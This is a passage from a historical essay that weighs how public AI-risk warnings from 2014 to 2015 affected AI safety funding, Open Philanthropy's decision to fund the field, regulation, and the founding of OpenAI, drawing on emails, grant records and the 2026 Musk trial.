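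The budgets also hint that the alarm did some harm. Less than $0.2 million of the 2016 spending went to outreach. Farquhar explains that safety organisations were being careful to avoid messages that might frame the subject unhelpfully. He doesn't mention Musk or Hawking, but the organisations had good reason to be careful after two years of headlines about killer robots.

### Funding in 2025 and 2026

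AI safety funding is now much larger. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reports committing $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. One of this year's grants, $160 million for a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, is 24 times what the entire field spent in 2016.

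Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists thirteen funders. The table shows the four best known and the total for all thirteen.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Two funds for AI and other catastrophic risks in 2025; all catastrophic risks in 2026 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Mostly gifts by donors whom it advises |
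| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | "AI resilience", which is broader than AI safety |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly AI risk; Tallinn's money, joined in 2026 by Dustin Moskovitz's |
| All thirteen | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion | Some money appears twice |

Manifund's figures count what donors give and exclude companies' own safety teams, so they don't continue Farquhar's series, which counted each year's spending on safety work, including by those teams. Donors also commit money years ahead. Coefficient Giving's grant of more than $70 million to the research group Redwood Research covers two years, and its $68 million for the forecasting organisation Epoch AI covers three. Farquhar would have spread both over the years of the work.

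The definition of AI safety has also widened. Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025 is $58 million lower than Manifund's because the two organisations define the field differently. The OpenAI Foundation says its resilience programme supports practical technical solutions that maximise AI's benefits and minimise its risks. According to Manifund, the programme covers biological threats, cyberattacks and AI's effect on young people as well as the safety of AI models. In June the foundation said it was finalising grants worth more than $130 million, but by November it had not published a list, so it is impossible to tell how much is for AI safety in Farquhar's sense.

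Governments, which barely appeared in Farquhar's estimates, now pay for safety research too. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. The institute leads the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that Canada's research programme on AI safety joined with $1 million for four projects. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and two of Manifund's thirteen funders have also put money into the Alignment Project, so adding it to the philanthropic total would count some gifts twice.

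Spending on AI safety is still small compared with the money that goes into building AI. Google reportedly paid $400 million for DeepMind in January 2014, more than 200 times what the whole safety field spent that year. The backers of OpenAI pledged $1 billion in December 2015, about 300 times the field's spending that year. In 2023 investors put $25.2 billion into generative AI alone, around 150 times what Coefficient Giving committed to safety in 2024. These ratios are rough because a purchase price, a pledge and a year's investment are different things. They suggest that safety funding has perhaps grown only about as fast as the AI industry.

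### Why the later growth says little about 2014

Funding has grown about a thousandfold since 2014, without adjusting for changes in definition. Funders attribute the $1.85 billion to recent events rather than to warnings like Musk's 2014 remark that AI developers were "summoning the demon". Coefficient Giving's reasons for giving more did not exist in 2014. It says that powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and cites rapid progress in AI capabilities, AI agents that write code, and the revenue of the leading companies. It also wants safety organisations to be ready for new donors.

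AI has also made the donors richer. The OpenAI Foundation has money to give because it owns a large stake in OpenAI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, two of the field's main donors, also have much of their wealth tied up in AI, and worries about what a crash would do to safety budgets. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) linked the next wave of money to AI companies' stock-market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. It has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Some of that will presumably go to AI safety. An AI boom would have produced this wealth even without Hawking's warning to the BBC.

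A better argument for a lasting effect is that early money trains people. Paul Christiano received $50,000 from the 2015 programme, and Jacob Steinhardt received $88,050 for a summer school. Both co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* a year later. Katja Grace's grant supported AI Impacts, which later ran the surveys of AI researchers. Giving these people a few years' head start could be worth far more than the grants themselves. But all three were interested in AI safety before they applied, and the programme helped them with Musk's money, which probably did not depend on his publicity.

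Open Philanthropy is the other possible link between 2015 and the present. It added a modest $1,186,000 to Musk's gift, and now expects to commit more than 800 times that amount in a single year. If the warnings had helped bring in this funder, they would have done more for AI safety's finances than Musk's $10 million did.

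## How the main funder explained its decision to give

Open Philanthropy published its reasoning while it was still making up its mind, which few donors do. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, first wrote about AI risk four years before Hawking's article, and in 2012 he advised people not to give. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, which he wrote in 2016, describes what happened in between. He and his colleagues also published their views online several times during that period, so readers can check his recollections against what they thought at the time.

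### Why Karnofsky said no in 2012

In 2007, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence behind them. That year, people Karnofsky met told him about Eliezer Yudkowsky and the institute now called MIRI. He found the subject fascinating and saw no particular reason to assume that a very powerful AI would share human values. In a post on the charity's blog, GiveWell (2010), he called it a shame that many people laughed off serious discussion of AI's dangers. He still didn't think MIRI was a good place to donate.

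The lack of expert support held him back. He reasoned that an important topic usually has a community of people with deep knowledge and credentials. MIRI's staff did not seem to be those people, and the real experts, whoever they were, weren't endorsing MIRI. The simplest explanation was that the experts had strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to make them.

Karnofsky also thought he knew the main counterargument. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he distinguished tools from agents. Google Maps is a tool because it works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the best action and then carry it out. He argued that almost all software works like Google Maps, that a very advanced AI could too, and that MIRI was ignoring this safer option.

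The same 2012 post lists MIRI's "lack of impressive endorsements" as a separate complaint. MIRI's supporters had pointed Karnofsky to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He knew of no statement by either man agreeing with MIRI's specific arguments, and wrote that clear public endorsements from them would shift his view somewhat. So a famous technologist could change his view a little, but only if they endorsed those arguments.

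### From silence to a priority

In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and began meeting people who worked on machine learning. He got the impression that their colleagues mostly either had no interest in MIRI's topics or avoided them for fear of appearing unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. If so, their silence was much weaker evidence against the risk than he had assumed.

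By then GiveWell was looking for long-term causes to which it could commit 5 to 30 million dollars a year, and in January 2014 it started investigating AI. By the end of April its staff had interviewed three senior computer scientists: Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Thomas Dietterich. Russell already held the view that later impressed Karnofsky. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) records him saying that nobody knew how to write down an acceptable set of values for a machine, and that training it with rewards would not avoid the problem, because somebody would still have to define what earns a reward.

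Russell also explained why so few of his colleagues worked on this. They had more urgent research to do, some of them considered the subject science fiction, and some took any talk of risk as a technophobic attack on their field. Russell described this defensiveness two months before the first of Hawking's and Musk's warnings, so they didn't create it, though they may have made it worse.

On 26 June 2014, *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger, 2014) set out the causes GiveWell was considering. Alexander Berger, a colleague of Karnofsky's, ranked AI below biosecurity and research on cooling the climate artificially. He was inclined to defer to the majority of AI researchers, who were not worried about powerful autonomous machines. But he had not seen any credible researcher publish a rigorous case for this lack of worry, and he noted that the topic was attracting "some highly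 credentialed people". He may have had Hawking and his co-authors in mind, since their article had appeared eight weeks earlier.

Karnofsky added in a note that he found the cause substantially more promising than Berger did. He was trying to find out whether researchers were inactive because they were justifiably confident that nobody needed to act yet, or whether they were inactive even though action might well help. He guessed the second. If this proved right, he wrote, "I hope to make this cause a priority".

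Bostrom's book came out the following month. Karnofsky had skimmed it before its release and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. The reception surprised him greatly, and he describes it as the most dramatic single influence on his thinking about the missing experts.

GiveWell paused its investigation when it heard about the Puerto Rico conference, and sent Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt to attend. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update" and listed AI among its priorities, though still behind biosecurity. Karnofsky now believed that the strong hidden counterarguments he had suspected didn't exist. He also came to think that there had never been a group of experts whose silence he could interpret, because no existing branch of computer science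 covered the problem.

Karnofsky also changed his mind about timing during 2015. When he announced in spring 2016 that AI would be a major priority, he gave at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would transform society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. Open Philanthropy planned to spend more senior staff time on AI that year than on any other cause.

### Which of his reasons the warnings could have caused

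The table sorts the main reasons Karnofsky gives for changing his mind by when they first appear and by whether Hawking's and Musk's dramatic warnings could have contributed to them.

| What moved Karnofsky | First appears | Could the warnings have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers seemed to have no concrete reasons for ignoring the risk | 2013 | No |
| Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem | February 2014 | No |
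| Bostrom's book got positive attention, including from public figures | After July 2014 | Partly |
| Published criticism of the book was unconvincing | After July 2014 | Perhaps, indirectly |
| Colleagues brought back encouraging reports from Puerto Rico | January 2015 | Only by making people keener to attend |
| Progress in machine learning made agents look easier to build than tools | Between 2012 and 2015 | No |
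| MIRI improved, and he grew more impressed by effective altruists | Between 2012 and 2015 | No |

Effective altruists (last row) try to work out how to do as much good as possible. Many had worried about AI long before it was a popular concern.

The strongest case that the warnings helped rests on the attention from public figures. Musk's tweet of August 2014 was both an endorsement and a dramatic warning, since it recommended Bostrom's book and compared AI to nuclear weapons. It came fairly close to what Karnofsky had wanted from Thiel and Kurzweil in 2012, a public statement tied to a particular argument. Musk's comment about "summoning the demon" and Hawking's remark to the BBC were not tied to one, so by that standard they should have counted for much less. Karnofsky doesn't mention either of them.

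Karnofsky and his colleagues took *The Myth of AI*, a discussion of Bostrom's book on the website Edge, as representative of the case against worrying, and were largely unconvinced by it. They agreed with Russell that many critics had missed the best arguments, for instance by attacking the idea of a conscious machine with negative emotions. That machine is closer to Musk's demon than to anything in Bostrom. If the headlines encouraged critics to attack this idea, they made the case against worrying look weaker than it was, and Karnofsky then counted that weakness as evidence. There is no direct evidence that the warnings helped in this way, and some critics would have thought of machines from films even without the headlines.

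Progress in machine learning did away with Karnofsky's 2012 objection that AI could be built as a safe tool rather than an agent. With reinforcement learning, an agent may be much easier to build than a tool. Karnofsky's tool was also supposed to display its reasoning for the user to check, but deep learning produces programs whose workings people can hardly inspect. No AI researcher seemed to be making the objection, which also counted against it, and none of these reasons depended on what celebrities said.

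The warnings didn't start Karnofsky's change of mind, though they could have strengthened or hastened it. He was already inclined to fund AI safety in June 2014, when the only dramatic warning was the Independent article, and GiveWell had begun its investigation before that.

### When attention puts a donor off

Open Philanthropy chooses causes that are important, tractable and neglected. Publicity can therefore be a reason not to give, because a widely discussed cause may no longer need the money. In 2015 Karnofsky worried that AI safety might stop being promising "just as I saw the case for it". The reception of the book, the open letter and Musk's gift had helped to persuade him, and he thought they might have persuaded other donors too. In March of that year Open Philanthropy was unsure what would be left to fund after Musk's $10 million.

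These doubts faded over the next year. Musk's grant programme received more good proposals than it could fund, and Open Philanthropy hired Daniel Dewey to survey the whole field. By 2016 Karnofsky saw major gaps in the field and considered AI risk highly neglected "despite recent media attention". Musk had shifted most of his effort to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

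The publicity therefore seems to have delayed funding for AI safety by some months at most. But Karnofsky's conclusion also gives reason to doubt that the warnings brought in donors. A year and a half after Elon Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon, Karnofsky's foundation had searched the field carefully and could name only Musk as another big private donor.

### The complaint about publicity

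In his spring 2016 announcement, Karnofsky also explained more clearly than any other supporter of AI safety how alarm might harm it. He believed that efforts to publicize the risks had contributed "to some degree" to crude or inaccurate media portrayals. These could lead governments to regulate too early, and researchers who opposed such regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of the risks, even sober discussion.

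He thought regulation at that point would probably do more harm than good, since it could slow down useful systems that posed little danger, or drive research underground or abroad. Because some of the attention had been exaggerated, he called premature regulation "already a live risk". He suspected his own grants could add to that risk, because people paid to study how criminals or governments might misuse AI would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible to their subject.

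Less than a year earlier, Open Philanthropy had been less worried. In the August 2015 write-up of its investigation, Karnofsky and his colleagues guessed that work on AI risk would make unwarranted regulation less likely. They reasoned that careful policy research would help officials judge whether new rules were needed, and that officials would feel less need for rules if computer scientists were visibly dealing with the problem. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) gives the same judgement. The two positions are compatible, because the earlier one is about research and the later one is mostly about publicity.

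Karnofsky doesn't name Hawking or Musk in the complaint. "Trying to raise the profile" of the risks could equally describe Bostrom, MIRI or the Future of Life Institute (FLI), so it would be wrong to quote him as judging Musk's "demon" remark. Praise from public figures was also one of the things that had changed his own mind, so he could consistently believe that publicity had helped in his case and was doing damage elsewhere.

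Other people in the field were cautious too. Farquhar, writing for AI Impacts in 2017, largely blamed this caution for the shortage of outreach projects. He thought somebody might usefully fill the gap within a year or two, and acknowledged that *Superintelligence* arguably counted as outreach by Bostrom's institute.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), however, had decided by October 2015 to seek more public attention for AI, along with biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change, according to its *2015 A Year in Review*. It then hired someone to write and select news. Open Philanthropy helped to pay for this with a $100,000 grant in 2016. In *Future of Life Institute general support*, the funder explained that it found media discussion of AI risk "often unclear and poorly informed" and hoped that FLI could improve it, though it doubted that what FLI had published so far would do so.

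If the caution went too far, it may have been one of the harms the dramatic warnings caused. An organisation that avoids journalists for fear of another Terminator headline leaves the subject to people who don't mind such headlines. Nobody has estimated how many calm articles went unwritten for this reason.

### What governments did

The fear of early regulation is easier to test. On 12 October 2016, about five months after Karnofsky called it a live risk, the White House and a committee of British MPs both published reports on AI.

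The American officials had heard the warnings. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces the passage in which they describe superintelligent machines escaping human control, a long-standing subject of science fiction, and observe that "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders have highlighted these fears". They conclude that such long-term concerns should have "little impact on current policy". Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) reports that they expected general-purpose AI to be decades away. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) notes, with some relief on researchers' behalf, that the White House was not pushing for broad regulation.

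In Britain, safety researchers contributed directly to the inquiry. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists a joint written submission from FHI, the Cambridge centre, FLI and the Global Priorities Project. The committee's acting chair, Tania Mathias, still said it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field", but she wanted careful scrutiny of AI's ethical and legal effects to begin at once (Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*).

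The MPs themselves worried about accidental bias, decisions that nobody can explain, and how to verify that a system works as intended (Digital Watch's *UK parliamentary committee calls for proactive measures to tackle challenges*). Verification was also one of the four technical problems in the document attached to FLI's open letter. The MPs proposed a governance body, a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, to develop principles (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Back to the future*, 2016). In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI likewise judged that blanket regulation of AI would be inappropriate at that stage, and preferred to leave the matter to each industry's existing regulators.

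So the regulation that Karnofsky feared had not arrived in either country by 2018. Neither had the regulatory oversight Musk had requested, so early regulation was neither a harm nor a benefit of the warnings. The 2016 survey of machine-learning authors suggests that most researchers had not turned hostile.

Karnofsky still had some reason to worry. He called regulation a risk and never said it was likely, and some of the proposals that Galanos traced in 2016 did cite Hawking. Officials may also have held back partly because safety researchers had not joined in the alarm, in which case the caution worked. But the White House passage suggests a simpler explanation, which is that officials knew what famous people were saying about superintelligence, associated it with science fiction, and made policy for the AI that already existed.

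### How much one donor's memory can settle

Karnofsky wrote his account within about two years of the main events, and much of it matches the earlier documents. The 2012 post does contain the inference from missing endorsements, and he quotes his June 2014 note accurately. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016), a shorter version for the Open Philanthropy blog, gives the same sequence of community, book and conference.

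In his 2016 account, Karnofsky lists Russell's agreement as part of the reaction to Bostrom's book, but Russell had told GiveWell much the same thing more than four months before the book came out. Karnofsky may have been thinking of Russell's public comments on Edge. Either way, the account makes the book's reception look a little more decisive than it was.

In March 2015 Open Philanthropy attributed its "major update" to Musk's gift and to the open letter, which made it "fairly clear" that a wide variety of experts saw real risks. In 2016 Karnofsky stressed that he had not read the letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, and had relied instead on everything he knew, including what people told him about the conference. These explanations are consistent, since experts can see real risks without agreeing with Bostrom. But in 2016 Karnofsky relied less on the public letter and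 more on private impressions that outsiders can't examine.

The August 2015 write-up falls between the two, and its reasoning about the signatures is peculiar. Karnofsky and his colleagues argued that if the signatories meant to support research on losing control of AI, that was a reason to take the problem seriously. If the signatories didn't mean this, then people well placed to examine the problem were failing to do so, which was also a reason to worry. Both points have some merit, but together they mean that no interpretation of the signatures could have counted against the cause. This suggests that Karnofsky and his colleagues had largely made up their minds by then.

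Karnofsky and GiveWell also had personal ties to AI safety organizations. Karnofsky shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI, but judged his changing social circle a relatively minor factor. GiveWell disclosed that MIRI's executive director lived with two of its analysts and that the director's predecessor, Luke Muehlhauser, now worked for GiveWell. These people could have made the case for AI safety to Karnofsky even if Hawking had never mentioned AI.

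Karnofsky asked himself whether he had resisted for so long because he didn't want to be associated with low-status people and arguments. He wrote that it didn't feel that way, but that he knew of no good way to tell. If status did play a part, Hawking and Musk helped by making the subject respectable. His testimony can't rule this out, because he would be poorly placed to notice it.

Open Philanthropy would probably have funded AI safety without the dramatic warnings, though perhaps somewhat later. It is less clear that it would have done so without Bostrom's book, because Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to dismiss the book and changed his mind when they didn't. If the warnings influenced him, it was most likely by contributing to the book's success, but we can't tell from his account how much they contributed.

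### Tallinn and the Leverhulme Trust

Jaan Tallinn's case is simpler because he was convinced before Hawking and Musk gave their warnings, so they can't be credited with his decision to give. In a conversation recorded by GiveWell (2011), three years before the warnings, he was already trying to persuade Karnofsky. He repeated what Moshe Looks of Google had told an Oxford conference, that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it’s annoying to admit that he’s right". Tallinn also wanted research on tripwires, hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to behave abnormally. He was a major donor to MIRI and later paid for the Puerto Rico conference.

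The warnings are more likely to have attracted the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in all subjects. In December 2015 it awarded Cambridge 10 million pounds for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence, to study AI's near-term and long-term effects. The grant followed a year and a half of headlines, but also the book, the conference and the letter, so its timing alone doesn't show which of them interested the trust in the subject. The university already had a centre for existential risk, whose founders had been making the case for such research since 2012.

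## Whether the warnings also drew money into building AI

Some people acted on their fear of AI by funding safety research, and some by trying to build AI themselves. Musk promised $10 million for safety research, and eleven months later he helped found OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. If the warnings of 2014 and 2015 led people to build AI as well as to study its dangers, they may have harmed AI safety more than the money they raised helped it. Many people who argue this, including Yudkowsky, are themselves very worried that AI could cause human extinction.

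### From worried founders to faster progress

The argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who believes that AI could destroy humanity must also believe that it could become immensely powerful.
2. Some of the people who come to believe this are rich or technically gifted. They conclude that somebody will build such AI anyway, so it had better be someone careful.
3. They start AI companies, or pay for them.
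4. The new companies speed up progress, because they bring in money and talent and give existing companies a rival.
5. Faster progress leaves safety researchers less time.

Hawking's and Musk's warnings are to blame for drawing money into building AI only if the founders became alarmed because of those public statements rather than older writing, Bostrom's book or private conversations.

The usual examples are DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded. It is easy to document that worried people started a company, but much harder to show that AI advanced faster as a result. In *The toxoplasma of AGI doom and capabilities*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant asks what evidence there is that talk of doom drives progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at virtually every intellectual task). They think OpenAI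 did speed up progress, but doubt that anything else had as large an effect, and credit most advances to people who barely understand the arguments about doom. If they are right, the case that talk of doom sped up AI depends largely on OpenAI.

### What Altman and Musk wrote in 2015

Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made many of its founders' emails public, and Habryka's *OpenAI email archives* collects them. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

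In June Altman sent Musk a plan for a laboratory that would create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Five people would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Altman and Musk had also discussed a public letter on regulation, but Altman now wanted to hold it back until the laboratory was under way, partly because he expected more people to support the letter then. Musk, who had publicly called for regulatory oversight at MIT eight months earlier, answered "Agree on all", so in this case a plan to build AI delayed a precaution he had asked for.

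In November, Musk offered to take time away from his other companies, explaining that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief" (The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026)). He had told the audience at MIT something similar, so the fear he expressed in public was also one of his reasons for building AI.

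He was just as afraid of DeepMind, which Google had owned since early 2014. He suggested naming the new laboratory "Freemind", to contrast with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that "if they win, it will be really bad news". He also thought DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. These emails are at least as much about who would control AI as about what it might do to everyone, which was the subject of Hawking's warning.

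The emails are good evidence of motive because Altman and Musk wrote them privately at the time. Still, Altman was asking for help from a rich man known to fear AI, so he had a reason to stress the danger. None of these messages mentions Hawking. One commenter on *OpenAI email archives* suspects that Musk would have found some reason to build AI himself no matter who ran Google, because people like him want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it better than anyone else.

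Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, objected to OpenAI on safety grounds, writing to Musk in January 2016 that making AI openly available would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed ("Yup"). The leaders of both laboratories took the danger seriously, and each thought the other's approach made it worse.

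### A calm announcement

OpenAI announced its launch as a non-profit on 11 December 2015. In the announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to seek "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest" and to encourage its researchers to publish their work. Its founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly". They didn't mention extinction or demons. The Future of Life Institute reprinted the text the same day in *OpenAI announced* (2015).

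Although Musk drafted part of the announcement, its tone is much closer to that of the January open letter than to that of his remark at MIT. He told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. While they were choosing a name, he had asked for one that didn't sound "too ominous". Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, also wanted wording that would appeal to researchers. Musk evidently thought it wise to leave out the dramatic language when he needed to hire AI scientists.

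Musk still thought AI was dangerous. In April 2016 a New York Times researcher told his office that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had called his fears "hysterical". Musk replied that AI was a double-edged sword, that people should approach it cautiously, and that no single company or person should control it. "That is why we created OpenAI," he added. The same month he asked Nvidia's chief executive for an early supercomputer for OpenAI, which he described as a non-profit trying to develop safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

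### How much of the billion arrived

OpenAI's founders announced that their backers had committed $1 billion, though they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Higginbotham (2015) repeated the figure five days later in *Here's Why Elon Musk and Everyone Else Is Betting Big on AI*. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to name a much bigger sum "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and said he would cover whatever others didn't provide.

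Most of the promised $1 billion never arrived. According to OpenAI (2024), its non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, or roughly $135 million in total. Musk once put his share at about $100 million, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives $38 million. In February 2016 he agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, but he stopped his quarterly payments in August 2017, during a quarrel over who would control a planned for-profit company.

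The table compares the sums for 2015 and 2016. The figures for the safety field are Farquhar's estimates.

| Money in 2015 and 2016 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Spending by the whole AI safety field, 2015 | $3.3 million |
| Spending by the whole AI safety field, 2016 | $6.6 million |
| Musk's grants for safety research, per year | $2 million |
| Pledges to OpenAI, December 2015 | $1 billion |
| OpenAI's income on its tax return, 2016 | about $13 million |
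| Musk's gifts to OpenAI, 2016 | $15.4 million |

Musk's gifts for 2016 are larger than OpenAI's total reported income, probably because some of them went through another non-profit before OpenAI could accept donations itself.

The pledges to OpenAI were far larger than the safety field's budget, but OpenAI's actual income in 2016 was only about twice what the field spent that year. Still, Musk gave OpenAI nearly eight times as much in 2016 as he provided for safety grants. If money for OpenAI counts as money for building AI, then Musk, acting out of fear of AI, funded far more building than safety research.

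Not everyone would have classified it that way at the time. In 2016 Karnofsky described Musk as putting his time and money into OpenAI "and its efforts to mitigate potential risks". Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures, the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, later became a major OpenAI donor, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. A donor worried about AI could therefore give to a company building it and regard the gift as a contribution to safety.

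### What the trial added

Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose reached a jury in Oakland in April 2026. He told jurors that AI "could kill us all" and brought up *The Terminator* (Fortune (2026)). He also described an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, in which he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Musk, Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived, then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk said this insult was the reason OpenAI exists (Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*). He had wanted a counterweight to Google because he thought no other organisation then had comparable funds, hardware or researchers (Jamaica Gleaner (2026)).

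Musk had an interest in telling the story this way, since his case depended on OpenAI having begun as a charity to protect humanity, but the emails support the main point, that he feared both AI and Google. His biographer Walter Isaacson places the argument in 2013, a year before Musk's or Hawking's warnings made headlines. If Isaacson is right, Musk formed the motive for OpenAI in a private conversation before the public warnings.

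The court did not settle the founders' motives, so the documents are more useful than the verdict for the history of the warnings. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted their advisory verdict. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

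### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many of "us" interested in AGI and helping DeepMind get funded when hardly anybody took the idea seriously (Smoking Robot). According to Alton's *The end is nigh*, Altman has also called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

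This was partly a jab at a critic who was accusing AI developers of endangering everyone, but the claim about DeepMind has some support. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with the investor Peter Thiel.

All this happened before the warnings of 2014. DeepMind already existed in January 2011, and Google bought it about three months before Hawking's article in The Independent. Altman's remark is therefore evidence that writing about superintelligence can attract people to building it, but not that Hawking's or Musk's public statements did. Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast who wanted to hasten superintelligence, and some of his readers may have been drawn by its promise rather than its danger.

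### Whether AI would have advanced as fast anyway

Companies were investing heavily in deep learning before OpenAI existed. Google reportedly paid $400 million for DeepMind, about 30 times OpenAI's income in 2016. On the day OpenAI launched, Musk told its staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". In February 2016 Brockman listed what rivals were paying researchers OpenAI wanted to hire. One earned $800,000 a year at Facebook, and another received $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google. Hiring seventeen people at that Google rate would have used up OpenAI's 2016 income.

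OpenAI also recruited people who were already working on AI, including Sutskever, who came from Google, so hiring him did not add a researcher to the field. But the competition pushed up pay. Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team, and OpenAI raised every founding member's salary by $100,000 the day after the launch. Higher salaries presumably drew more people into AI eventually.

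If OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by three years, safety researchers lost three years, even if the technology was inevitable. Some people reply that market forces would have produced AGI eventually, so the choice was between AI with a warning and AI without one, but this doesn't account for the lost time.

In its early years, even people close to OpenAI doubted that it could keep up. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, warned in January 2018 that a laboratory which published its research but could not compete with Google might be "making things worse", because Google could copy its advances for free. That December, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at 0% without a dramatic change in execution and resources. Altman turned to Microsoft for the billions he thought he needed. The money that made OpenAI a serious rival to Google came mainly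 from Microsoft, but donors frightened by AI had paid for the laboratory in which Microsoft invested.

Another reply is that worried founders also hire safety researchers. Altman's early plans included a safety board that would act as a "second key" before OpenAI released anything dangerous, and bylaws requiring the directors' consent for such releases. OpenAI's 2016 tax return lists a safety team among its accomplishments, and some of its researchers co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. But Farquhar's estimate of companies' safety spending in 2016 leaves at most $600,000 for OpenAI after subtracting DeepMind's share. That is less than 5% of OpenAI's income. By his method, it equals about two full-time staff, at a time when OpenAI had 52 employees.

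### Harm, help or both

OpenAI's founding bears on two of the four claims about the warnings. Its safety team is slight evidence that the warnings brought money to AI safety. The rest of its budget is evidence against the claim that the warnings had good side effects, if OpenAI made AI advance faster. It probably did, at least once it had Microsoft's money, because it gave Google a serious competitor. If so, founding OpenAI could easily have done more harm than good, because two safety researchers in 2016 would hardly make up for having even one year less to prepare for advanced AI.

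The public warnings seem to account for only a small part of either effect. Musk already feared AI before he spoke at MIT, and his fear of Google came from people he knew. The warnings' influence on Altman is less clear. He and Musk had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, according to a commenter on *OpenAI email archives*, and both met Bostrom in 2015. This suggests that the book influenced Altman more than the headlines did. But Altman also wanted Musk's public support because it would help with recruiting, and Musk's warnings had made him the best-known businessperson worried about AI.

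Whether the warnings helped bring about OpenAI depends on why Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015. A message or diary entry from the preceding year in which he credited Hawking's or Musk's public statements would show that the warnings were partly responsible. They contributed little if he would have written the same email after reading Bostrom and watching DeepMind.

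## Comparison with earlier warnings about nanotechnology and genetic engineering

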